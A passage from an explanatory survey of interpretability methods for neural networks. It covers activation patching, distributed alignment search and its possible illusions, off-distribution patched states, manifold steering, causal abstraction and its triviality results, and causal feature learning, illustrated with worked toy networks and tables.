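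The main experiment tested circles found by a probe, so the researchers also tested the plane found by clustering, in layer 8 of Mistral on the weekday task. After the swap, the model favoured the predicted day over the original answer by an average score difference of 2.01, or odds of about 7 to 1. With the probe fitted to that layer, the difference was 2.58, or about 13 to 1. When the researchers used both in layer 6 without refitting them, the plane still produced a difference of 2.32, but the probe had no effect.

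They also placed the state at points inside and outside the circle, from its centre to twice its radius. The results suggest that the angle determines which day Mistral uses, in which case each day occupies a wedge of the plane. With seven equally spaced days, each wedge is also the region nearest to that day's point, so grouping by distance and grouping by effect give the same groups here.

### A patched direction can mislead

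Engels and colleagues used labels to find their circle, but did not train it to change the model's answers. Distributed alignment search (DAS), by contrast, adjusts a direction until patching along it makes the model answer as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. Makelov and colleagues found that such a direction can succeed by combining a component that does not affect the output with one that is normally inactive.

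Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version in which the hidden vector is (x, 0, x) and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is "causally disconnected", meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is "dormant", meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

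| What the researcher copies from the source run | New hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Position along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Copying the value along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the output to 5, although copying both units in full doesn't change it. The source vector is 4/√2 further along this direction than the base vector, so the patch adds 2 to each of the two units. The change in the first unit has no effect, but the second unit now has a value of 2, which counts double in the output. In normal runs, x reaches the output only through the third unit, but a researcher who saw only the outputs might conclude that the network carries x along the patched direction.

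Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence that mentions Mary and John, then mentions John again as the person giving something away, and breaks off just before the recipient's name. The right completion is "Mary". Earlier research had found that certain parts of the model signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later parts use this signal to pick the other name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for this signal in the hidden units of layer 8's MLP, a block of ordinary units to which earlier analysis had assigned no role in the task. They also used it to find a direction in the residual stream at layer 8, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

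The table gives the average drop in the model's preference for the right name after a patch and the share of answers that flipped. A drop of 100% means the model has no preference left.

| Patched state | Drop in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, all hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
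| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, the direction had a much larger effect than all the units together, but most of that effect disappeared without the part of the direction that later layers ignore, whereas the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues then trained a direction on an MLP with random weights in the same position. It had an even larger effect than the original MLP direction, so the result did not depend on what the MLP had learned.

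Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common. If two parts of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, an MLP between them receives the signal even if it doesn't use it, so some of its hidden directions vary with the signal. The MLP's output weights can also write almost any vector into the stream, so activity along some other hidden direction can reproduce the signal. A patch can combine these two kinds of direction. They therefore recommend patching the residual stream, because the signal can't bypass it, and checking more than the final output.

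### The reply, and what later work settled

Wu and colleagues, who include some of the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion", partly because the test of removing a direction's disconnected part would also class a correct direction as an illusion. They applied the test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries x. Changes along (0, −1, 2) don't affect the output, and the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), lies partly along that vector. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along what is left raises the output from 1 to only 1.8.

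The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, so it does better on the test than the right one. If we rescale what remains of each direction to length 1 before patching, both outputs become 5. With or without rescaling, we can't use the test to tell which direction is the right one in this network.

Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets about 91% right, which they interpreted as a failure to find anything. A patch can also cut the model's preference for the right name by about half without changing its answer, for example by lowering that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues replied that four parts of the model write the name signal and three read it, so one component may contribute without flipping many answers by itself.

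The two groups also disagree about factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate MLP direction in GPT-2 XL for each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Intervening along these directions often changed the model's answer, while copying the whole MLP state had a negligible effect. Wu and colleagues replied that a direction trained on one pair only has to produce one fixed answer, and will probably not work for other facts. This is a sound objection to the training method, and Makelov and colleagues themselves found the problem strongest with small datasets.

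Neither criticism solves the problem in the three-unit network. Wu and colleagues regard such results as discoveries about distributed representations, and note that one computation can have several correct descriptions. But the patched vector gives the second unit a value of 2, which it never has in a normal run, so the experiment shows only that this unit could carry x.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure part of the disagreement by comparing the effect of patching along each trained direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, which requires no training. In a linear network, the effects of patching along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the three-unit example, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output by +4, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes it by −4, and patching the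 third unit changes it by +4. The sum is +4, the same as the effect of patching the whole state. A training method that rewards large effects can select a direction with an effect of +4 and leave out the direction whose effect of −4 normally cancels it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that the same sum holds approximately in nonlinear networks when the change is small. They then measured it in fourteen language models. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Directions trained with the usual DAS objective had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. Training DAS to match the effect of changing the input typically brought the directions' effect within about 3% of it.

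In six smaller models, patching the usual DAS directions had significantly larger effects than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, patching the trained direction had a significant positive effect but patching the whole state did not, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside every trained one. They also recommend not counting a direction as evidence that the network uses a place if only the direction has an effect there.

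This shows that a large effect can come from the training objective, so it is not stronger evidence by itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that what to call such effects remains unsettled. Their comparison also doesn't identify every misleading direction. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted has a larger effect than the whole state, at 140.7% against 123.6%.

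Another remedy is to choose directions without looking at their effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activation space into parts that are as statistically independent as possible. In the three-unit network, this criterion would rule out both (1, 1, 0)/√2 and the third unit, because the rest of the vector varies in step with each of them. The method would instead give (1, 0, 1)/√2, the line on which all the natural vectors lie. Patching along that line gives (5, 0, 5), a state the network does reach.

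### States the network never visits

Even the correct patch of the third unit produces (1, 0, 5), a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They proved that patching coordinates in every combination eventually produces a state outside the natural region, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also found that interventions using DAS, sparse autoencoders and differences between averages produced unnatural states in practice.

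An unnatural state does no harm to a claim about the output if the later layers ignore what is unnatural about it. It is misleading when it switches on a part of the network that would otherwise be silent. Grant and colleagues constructed an example with four activations, h₁ to h₄, feeding three units that output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

- unit 1 has the total 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5;
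- unit 2 has the total h₂ − 0.5;
- unit 3 has the total h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄.

The network answers "A" if any of these units is active. Class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. Class B has the states (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the units.

The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to "A", as predicted. But only unit 3 is active, and no natural input activates it, so the mechanism behind this change explains none of the network's normal answers.

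In the same example, the centre of class A, which is the average of its two states, is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units output 0 for this centre, so the network doesn't classify it as A, although it classifies both members correctly. A researcher who patched in the centre and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that the class has no influence.

An unnatural state can also seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues extended the example so that the same patch gives "A" in some contexts and a third answer, "C", in others, even though those contexts would not produce "C" without the patch. A researcher would have to test every context to rule out such changes.

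To partly remedy this, Grant and colleagues added a term to DAS training that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small amount of this term kept the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a simulated task, it also helped the trained directions work on classes left out of training. But the class A example shows that such an average can be a poor target, and they acknowledge that staying closer to natural states does not guarantee that hidden routes stay inactive.

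*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, can flag suspicious patches. It measures how far each patched state is from the natural average, allowing for how much states normally vary in each direction. It flags states beyond a set distance and classifies them as "pernicious" if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect, and "harmless" otherwise. The distance is informative, but the classification is crude. A patch that works for the right reason can have a large effect and be classified as pernicious, and one that changes behaviour only in other contexts would be classified as harmless.

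Steering has the same problem, because adding a longer vector tends to push the state further from natural ones. *Why Steering Works* (2026) includes this in a model of why strong steering damages a language model's abilities, though it assumes the link rather than deriving it. The vector's direction matters as well as its length. If the days of the week lie on a circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% of the radius from the centre, far from the state for any day.

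In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared such straight lines with curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activation vectors of all prompts with the same answer, such as Wednesday, and fitted a smooth curve through these cluster centres. When they moved the activation vector along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it along the straight line, the answer tended to jump between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

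They measured how much the model's output probabilities deviated from those it produces without intervention. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the deviation was smaller along the curve by an average factor of 2.8. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for curved paths when a model has to produce numbers from a particular distribution. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes a method that learns the curve from the data without labels.

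Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path through the model's natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring those activations to follow the curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The arrangement of the clusters therefore affects the outputs, and a list of separate clusters would omit that arrangement. For ages, the match was only 0.47, against 0.24 for a straight line, so many of the activations that produced natural outputs were some distance from the curve.

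## Causal abstraction as a standard for coarse descriptions

A patching test needs a prediction of what the network will do after a swap. If the coarse description is informal, as in "the model reads the day from its position on a circle", a researcher must work out each prediction by hand and may be generous about what counts as a match. Causal abstraction is stricter because the researcher writes the description as a small program, intervenes on the program and the network in matching ways, and checks whether the results agree.

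### Intervening and then abstracting

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from the values of others. Suppose a program adds the numbers a, b and c in two steps:

S = a + b

total = S + c

For the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the total is 6. To intervene on S, we ignore its rule and set it to a value of our choice, but keep the rule for the total. If we set S to 4, the total becomes 7.

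A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its units' activations, and its weights and activation functions determine the rules. To compare the network with the program, we need an alignment, which assigns a group of the network's units to each of the program's variables and includes a map, τ, that translates each group's activations into a value of its variable. No unit can belong to two groups, and some may belong to none. A partition of activation space is a map of this kind, because it gives every activation vector the name of its region.

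Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a definition that builds on work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. The program H is a constructive abstraction of the network N if, for every input x and every intervention i that τ can translate,

τ(N_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

Causal abstraction requires two procedures to give the same result. In the first, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the resulting state. In the second, we translate the input and the intervention, then run the program. The groups of units in the alignment locate each variable in the network. A match under interventions does not do this by itself, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

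This requirement determines when an instruction such as "put the network in its noun state" is well defined. For example, a program might have one intermediate variable, K, which is "noun" for dog and cat and "verb" for run and eat, and turn its output on when K is "noun". If the network's readout weights are +1 and −1 and its threshold is 0, any noun vector turns the output on and any verb vector turns it off, so the program meets the requirement. If both weights are +1 and the threshold is 0.95, setting K to "verb" turns the network's output on if we use the vector for run and off if we use the vector for eat. The same intervention on the program then corresponds to two different results in the network, so no program with K as its only intermediate variable can match the network.

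### Two networks that add

In practice, researchers mostly test interchange interventions, also called activation patching. (*Causal Abstraction* (2023) also defines chains of these, in which the copied state comes from a run that already contains a swap.) *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds correctly but fails the test. Its three hidden units hold a + b, a + b + c, and c, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the network just copies the second unit to the output.

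We can build a second network by changing only the output weights, to 1, 0 and 1. This two-step network adds its first and third units, as the program does. For both networks, we hypothesize that the first hidden unit plays the role of S.

| Run | Hidden units | Program | Copying network | Two-step network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | (3, 6, 3) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Source (4, 0, 1) | (4, 5, 1) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
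| Base, with S from the source | (4, 6, 3) | 7 | 6 | 7 |

The swap should change the output from 6 to 7, but in the copying network it has no effect. The two networks have the same hidden vectors and output for every input, so they have the same cluster tree, and a probe reads a + b perfectly from both.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the fraction of swaps after which the network's output matches the program's. If a, b and c each range from 0 to 9 and we try every pair of inputs, the two-step network scores 100%. The copying network scores 6.7%, because the base and the source have the same a + b in 6.7% of pairs, and in those pairs the swap should change nothing.

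*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies the measure to how language models choose pronouns, and takes a high score to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. Whether a high score means this depends a good deal on how the researcher found the alignment.

### Searching for an alignment

A low score under one alignment doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the network may represent the variable somewhere else. Early studies tried one group of units after another, which takes too long in a large network and fails if the variable is spread across units that also have other functions.

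Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. Its hidden units are h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Suppose h₁ stores the first input. If we run the network on the base input (0, 1) but replace h₁ with its value from the source input (1, 1), the network should then act as if both inputs were 1 and output "true". But h₁ + h₂ is now 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "false" and the hypothesis fails.

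But the hidden vector is the input vector rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate it back, the first coordinate is x₁. Swapping that coordinate and rotating forward again gives the hidden vector for (1, 1). Its coordinates sum to 1.88, and the output is "true", as predicted.

Distributed alignment search, which the last section described for a single direction, looks for such rotations automatically. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many dimensions each variable gets. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation until swaps in the rotated space produce the outputs the program predicts, while the network's weights stay frozen.

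Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried it on a small network that had learned to compare two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. They tested three programs that solve the task. The first checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Before the final step, the second checks only the first pair, and the third only copies the first object. With 16 units per layer and the largest number of dimensions they tried for that size, the best scores were as follows.

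| What the program computes first | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Guessing gives 0.50. The test therefore checks more than whether a program gives the right answers, since the program that copies the first object also gives them. Alignments that used groups of whole units reached at most 0.73 for the program that compares both pairs.

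A perfect score does not always establish what a variable contains. The same researchers trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, where the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a perfect match with a program that has a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But they could also split the matching part of the layer almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity (scores of 0.97 and 0.98). BERT was storing the two words separately, and later layers computed the relation. The corresponding split failed in the pair-matching network, with scores near 0.50, so that network had computed whether the objects matched.

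They also ran the search on random networks that could not compare the pairs. Scores stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small but rose when it was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. With enough random hidden units, the search could find parts that happened to behave as the program required.

### What a score below 100% means

Networks trained on complicated tasks rarely match a program perfectly. A score of about 80% can arise in at least three ways.

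A description may score well even though it is false. Suppose the task has two possible answers, and the program predicts a changed answer in only 20% of swaps. A variable with no effect on the network would then score 80%, because the program predicts no change in the remaining swaps. This is why Geiger, Lu and colleagues give special attention to "impactful" swaps, the ones that should change the output. On those, the useless variable scores 0%, as the first unit of the copying network does.

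The description may instead be exactly true of some inputs. If it holds without exception for 90% of them, both members of a pair will come from that group in 81% of swaps. Or the failures may be scattered so widely that no large group of inputs is free of them. The description is then an approximation, and the score measures how good it is on average.

To tell these last two cases apart, Geiger, Lu and colleagues looked for the largest set of inputs on which a description holds completely. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences that a BERT model had classified correctly, tried all one million swaps between them, and linked two examples if the swaps in both directions gave the predicted answer. They searched for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other and at least one swap was impactful. For almost every variable they tested, this group contained a substantial share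 of the examples. The groups were much smaller for an older kind of network that had not learned the task well.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses different programs for different inputs. Inputs that fit none of them go to a program with no intermediate variables, which matches the network trivially because it has nothing internal to compare with the network. Accuracy alone is a poor goal because a researcher can always raise it by sending more inputs to this program, so the paper also counts how many inputs are explained by programs with intermediate variables.

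### Implementing a computation

Philosophers proposed early on that a physical system carries out a computation if its states map onto the computation's states so that one sequence mirrors the other. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such mappings are so easy to find that almost anything would count as computing almost anything. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation.

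*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to make this reply precise. A translation replaces the system's variables with new ones without losing information, as the 20-degree rotation does. In the paper's account, a system implements a program if the program is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the system.

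Their case rests on the view that to explain an event is to identify what made a difference to it, to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, and to show how one could control it. A program that matches a network under interventions does all this in terms people can understand. The program also gives the intermediate states a meaning. For example, a state represents that two faces have the same expression if it carries that information, the system uses the information in the task, and the state can be wrong.

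The last condition gives a reason to keep a program that scores below 100%. Suppose a network treats one pair of different faces as the same. A more accurate program would list that pair as an exception, and by its standard the network would have made no mistake. We can say that the network misrepresents the faces only if we prefer the simpler, slightly less accurate program.

The drawback of permitting translations is that the copying network now scores 100%, although its first unit still has no effect on the output. We can define new variables u = h₁, v = h₂ − h₁ and w = h₃. For every input, u is a + b, v is c, and the output is u + v. If we swap u and keep v and w, the base's hidden vector changes from (3, 6, 3) to (4, 7, 3) and the output is 7, as the program predicts. The new vector isn't unnatural, since the network also produces it for the input (4, 0, 3).

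Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a logical circuit with the same design. One part works out whether the first pair matches, another works out the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies the second part's answer. On their account, this circuit implements the program that checks each pair separately if we permit a suitable kind of translation, though they accept that many people would deny this.

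The example also distinguishes their theory from Shea's, in which the vehicles of content are clusters. In the copying network, both (4, 6, 3) and (4, 7, 3) have a first unit of 4, but their outputs are 6 and 7. The output therefore changes because a particular operation moves two units together, not because the activations are in the region where a + b reads as 4. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that the state carrying a meaning may be too abstract to identify with a set of points in activation space. A coarse description can then pass the test even if it does not correspond to any cluster that acts as a cause.

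### Matching almost any network to any algorithm

How much a match tells us depends on which translations we permit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we permit all of them, a network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it. They assume that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs always produce different activation vectors, in every layer;
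- in every layer, some activation vectors lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one unit and still have a unit to spare in every layer;
- the network solves the task.

The proof depends on letting the translation carry out the algorithm, so that the network only has to produce the final output. Since no two inputs share an activation vector, the vector identifies the input, and the translation can calculate from it whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the translation can map the new combination of values back to an activation vector that makes the later layers give the same answer as the algorithm.

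The two adding networks violate the second assumption. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both produce the hidden vector (3, 6, 3), so no translation of that layer could recover b + c, which is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second. An algorithm that first computes b + c therefore can't be matched to that layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues argue that large language models rarely lose information in this way, and show that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely doesn't, if we ignore rounding.

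The theorem only shows that a suitable translation exists. To test whether they could find one in practice, Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to act as translations. On the pair-matching task, rotations scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, as in the earlier study. The reversible networks scored close to 100% in every layer, so the apparent location of the variable depended on the kind of translation. The reversible networks also scored over 80% on pair-matching networks with random weights.

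The researchers then tested Pythia language models on the kind of name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues used. The algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet the search also matched the algorithm to the models with 31 and 70 million weights, which never learned it, and it reached 100% on untrained models of all sizes. These models do not meet the theorem's last assumption, so the theorem does not guarantee these results.

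Scores stayed near 50% with every kind of translation for only one algorithm, the program that copies the first object, probably because the reversible networks were too small to learn what was needed. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite such failures as evidence that the required translations are hard to find. This is true for this program but not in general, as the results with untrained language models show.

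### Linearity, simplicity and generalisation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the triviality result and keep their definition. They think we could hardly ask for more than full control over the system in the program's terms, for a fixed set of inputs and outputs. But they add that an implementation may explain little. We usually want to know what a network will do with inputs nobody has tried, how it will change with further training, and how it handles a task whose boundaries are vague. A child who compares faces by checking each pair should be able to do the same with arrows pointing up and down, but a translation defined only for the original faces gives no reason to expect this.

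This division is sensible, but most of the difficulty now lies in defining "explain". Determining whether clusters or features cause ordinary behaviour requires a way to exclude translations that perform the network's computation themselves, and researchers have considered three.

Linearity is the most common restriction. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the scores of rotations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas a reversible network with eight layers scored near 100% throughout. This inclined Sutter, Minder and colleagues to trust rotations, but they could not justify this formally, and rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Requiring linearity could also exclude real structure. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have stored symbols non-linearly, although Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case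 in a pretrained large language model.

A linear translation can also produce a false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) combined a direction in a model's activations that separates the inputs with another that changes the output, even though the model does not connect the two. They tested Pythia 1B on a made-up rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The model doesn't follow this rule, but a rotation followed by a linear stretch of just two dimensions found a "gender" variable that strongly controlled the verb, including on test sentences left out of the search.

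Their second case was the carry in addition, a variable that other researchers had seriously proposed. To add 27 and 64, a program can add the units digits, note that there is 1 to carry, and then add the tens. If we copy "nothing to carry" from 18 + 11 into this sum, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had found no rotation that gave Llama 3.1 8B such a variable. With the extra stretch, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found one that worked well. But when they removed the two dimensions it used, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This suggests that the model adds without them, though they note that other parts of the model could be compensating. The same difference between inputs could also shift the answer by numbers other than 10.

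Their theorem shows that a false match of this kind must exist when the inputs form two groups along one direction, and the groups are tight enough and far enough apart compared with the distance needed to change the output. Clear clusters therefore make a false match easier to produce, which is a problem for using such matches to confirm clusters. Rotations are safer because they don't stretch distances. For example, no rotation gives the copying network a perfect score, although the linear translation above does. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

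Simplicity is the second possible restriction. A more complex translation should count for less, just as a large probe that can memorise labels does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much accuracy should justify a given amount of complexity, and the earlier debate about probes did not produce one either.

The third check is generalisation. The reversible networks that Sutter, Minder and colleagues used as translations passed the ordinary test but scored poorly on names not used in training. This check can still miss a false variable, since the false gender variable worked on new sentences of the same kind. A stronger check uses inputs that differ in some way the program treats as irrelevant, such as prices in another currency. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which variables located by linear translations helped predict a model's behaviour on variants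 like these.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues also suggest looking at the geometry of the two-dimensional space they had found. They moved the activations to points throughout this space and recorded the output at each. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs respectively. For the false variables, the inputs were separated along one diagonal but the output changed along the other. The inputs therefore formed two distinct clusters, but the boundary between them was not where the model's output changed.

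### Whether two networks share an interpretation

All these tests start from a program that someone has proposed. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks work in the same way, without requiring a description of how either works. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

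To apply this to networks A and B, they first find the components that don't affect each network's behaviour on the task. Changing or removing these gives variants that should still work in the same way. In each round, they check whether one variant of A is at least as close to another variant of A as to a variant of B, and do the same for B. Closeness here means how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into the other's, in both directions. If s counts the checks in which a network's own variant is at least as close, over n rounds, the score is

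congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If A and B work differently, their own variants are closer every time, so s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If they work the same way, this should happen in about half the checks, so s/n and the score are both about 1.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose workings they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and two that count. They made 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the measure also reflects how different two algorithms are.

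They next used the name-completion task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes share one mechanism for it, while Pythia models share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. A researcher might therefore study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply the results to one with 2.8 billion, at least for this task.

This method still depends on similarity between activations, which was a poor guide to shared computation in the elephant-shaped and planted-pixel networks. However, the variants add some causal information. The two adding networks have identical hidden vectors, so comparing those vectors directly would make the networks look the same. But we can delete the first and third units of the copying network without changing its answers, leaving only the total. In the two-step network, we can instead delete the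 second unit, leaving a + b and c. A linear transformation can compute the total from a + b and c but cannot recover both from the total, so the variants differ.

The method is also limited because its variants are modifications of a given network, so they may not include a network that implements the same algorithm in a very different way. The variants also depend on correctly identifying the unimportant components, which requires interventions on each network before the comparison.

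## Grouping activations by their effects

The tests so far checked a proposed description, such as a cluster, a direction or a program, against the network. We can also build the description from the network's behaviour, by grouping activation vectors that have the same effects. Readout-weighted distance partly does this, since it doesn't count differences that the outgoing weights remove.

### Observational and causal partitions

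"Having the same consequences" is ambiguous. A barometer reading tells us what weather to expect, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, used this difference to define two partitions. They wrote about images that influence a person, an animal or a neuron, but the definitions apply equally to activation vectors. If h is a state and T is the behaviour we want to explain, then:

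- the observational partition groups states with the same P(T | h), the probability of the behaviour when we observe h;
- the causal partition groups states with the same P(T | do(h)), the probability of the behaviour when we set the state to h ourselves.

In the paper's main example, one coin toss decides whether an image contains a vertical bar, and another whether it contains a horizontal bar. The behaviour depends on the horizontal bar and on the coin for the vertical bar, but not on the vertical bar itself. Suppose the probability of the behaviour is 0.1, plus 0.5 if the image has a horizontal bar, plus 0.3 if the vertical bar's coin came up heads.

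| Bars in the image | P(T \| image) | P(T \| do(image)) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Vertical | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.75 |

When we observe a vertical bar, we learn that its coin came up heads, but when we draw one ourselves, the coin still has an even chance of heads and adds 0.15 on average. The observational partition therefore has four groups and the causal partition has two. The causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one, which means we can get it by merging observational groups without splitting any.

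By the Causal Coarsening Theorem, states with the same P(T | h) almost always have the same causal effects. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and behaviours, and that the behaviour comes after the state and does not influence it. Hidden variables, like the coin, may influence both. The proof shows that two states with different causal effects can have the same P(T | h) only if the probabilities satisfy a particular polynomial equation. The cases that satisfy it have measure zero, just as a randomly thrown dart has zero probability of hitting one exact point.

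Changing both 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.4 creates an exception. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar now have the same observed probability, 0.5, but their causal probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, so the causal partition would have to split an observational group.

Chalupka and colleagues stated the theorem too broadly, for all distributions that share a given observational partition. If that partition already groups those two kinds of image together, every distribution that shares it has the coincidence, and in this example the two kinds have different causal effects whenever the horizontal bar has any effect. A later version, restated in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025), instead fixes the causal partition and a partition that describes how the hidden variables affect the states.

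Where the theorem applies, a researcher can find the observational groups without experiments, then need only set one state from each group and merge the groups whose effects match. In a test with images of bars, Chalupka and colleagues trained a small network on labels found this way and used it to edit images to change the behaviour. About 40% of the edits failed at first, compared with about 6% after 20 rounds of testing edited images and retraining on the results. A likely reason for the early failures is that the edited images were unlike any the network had been trained on.

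### Neither partition groups by distance

To use the theorem, an analyst has to cluster estimates of P(T | h) rather than the activation vectors themselves. Under the theorem, each causal group is almost always made up of whole observational groups, but both kinds of group are defined in terms of the behaviour T, not the distance between states. In the earlier four-vector example, both partitions put A with the distant C, because their outputs are the same, and separate A from its near neighbour B, because their outputs differ.

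Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, showed the difference with a simulated brain recording. Some of their 100 simulated neurons tended to respond to a horizontal bar with a pulse of joint activity and to a vertical bar with a 30 Hz rhythm. The others did not respond to the image, but had a separate rhythm half the time. Clustering the recordings by similarity would split each true group in two, according to whether this unrelated rhythm was present.

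They instead showed the network 10,000 images and estimated how probable each recording was after each image. They grouped images with similar probabilities across the recordings, and grouped recordings with similar probabilities across the images. This recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response, and the irrelevant rhythm did not affect the groups.

### When observing a network is enough

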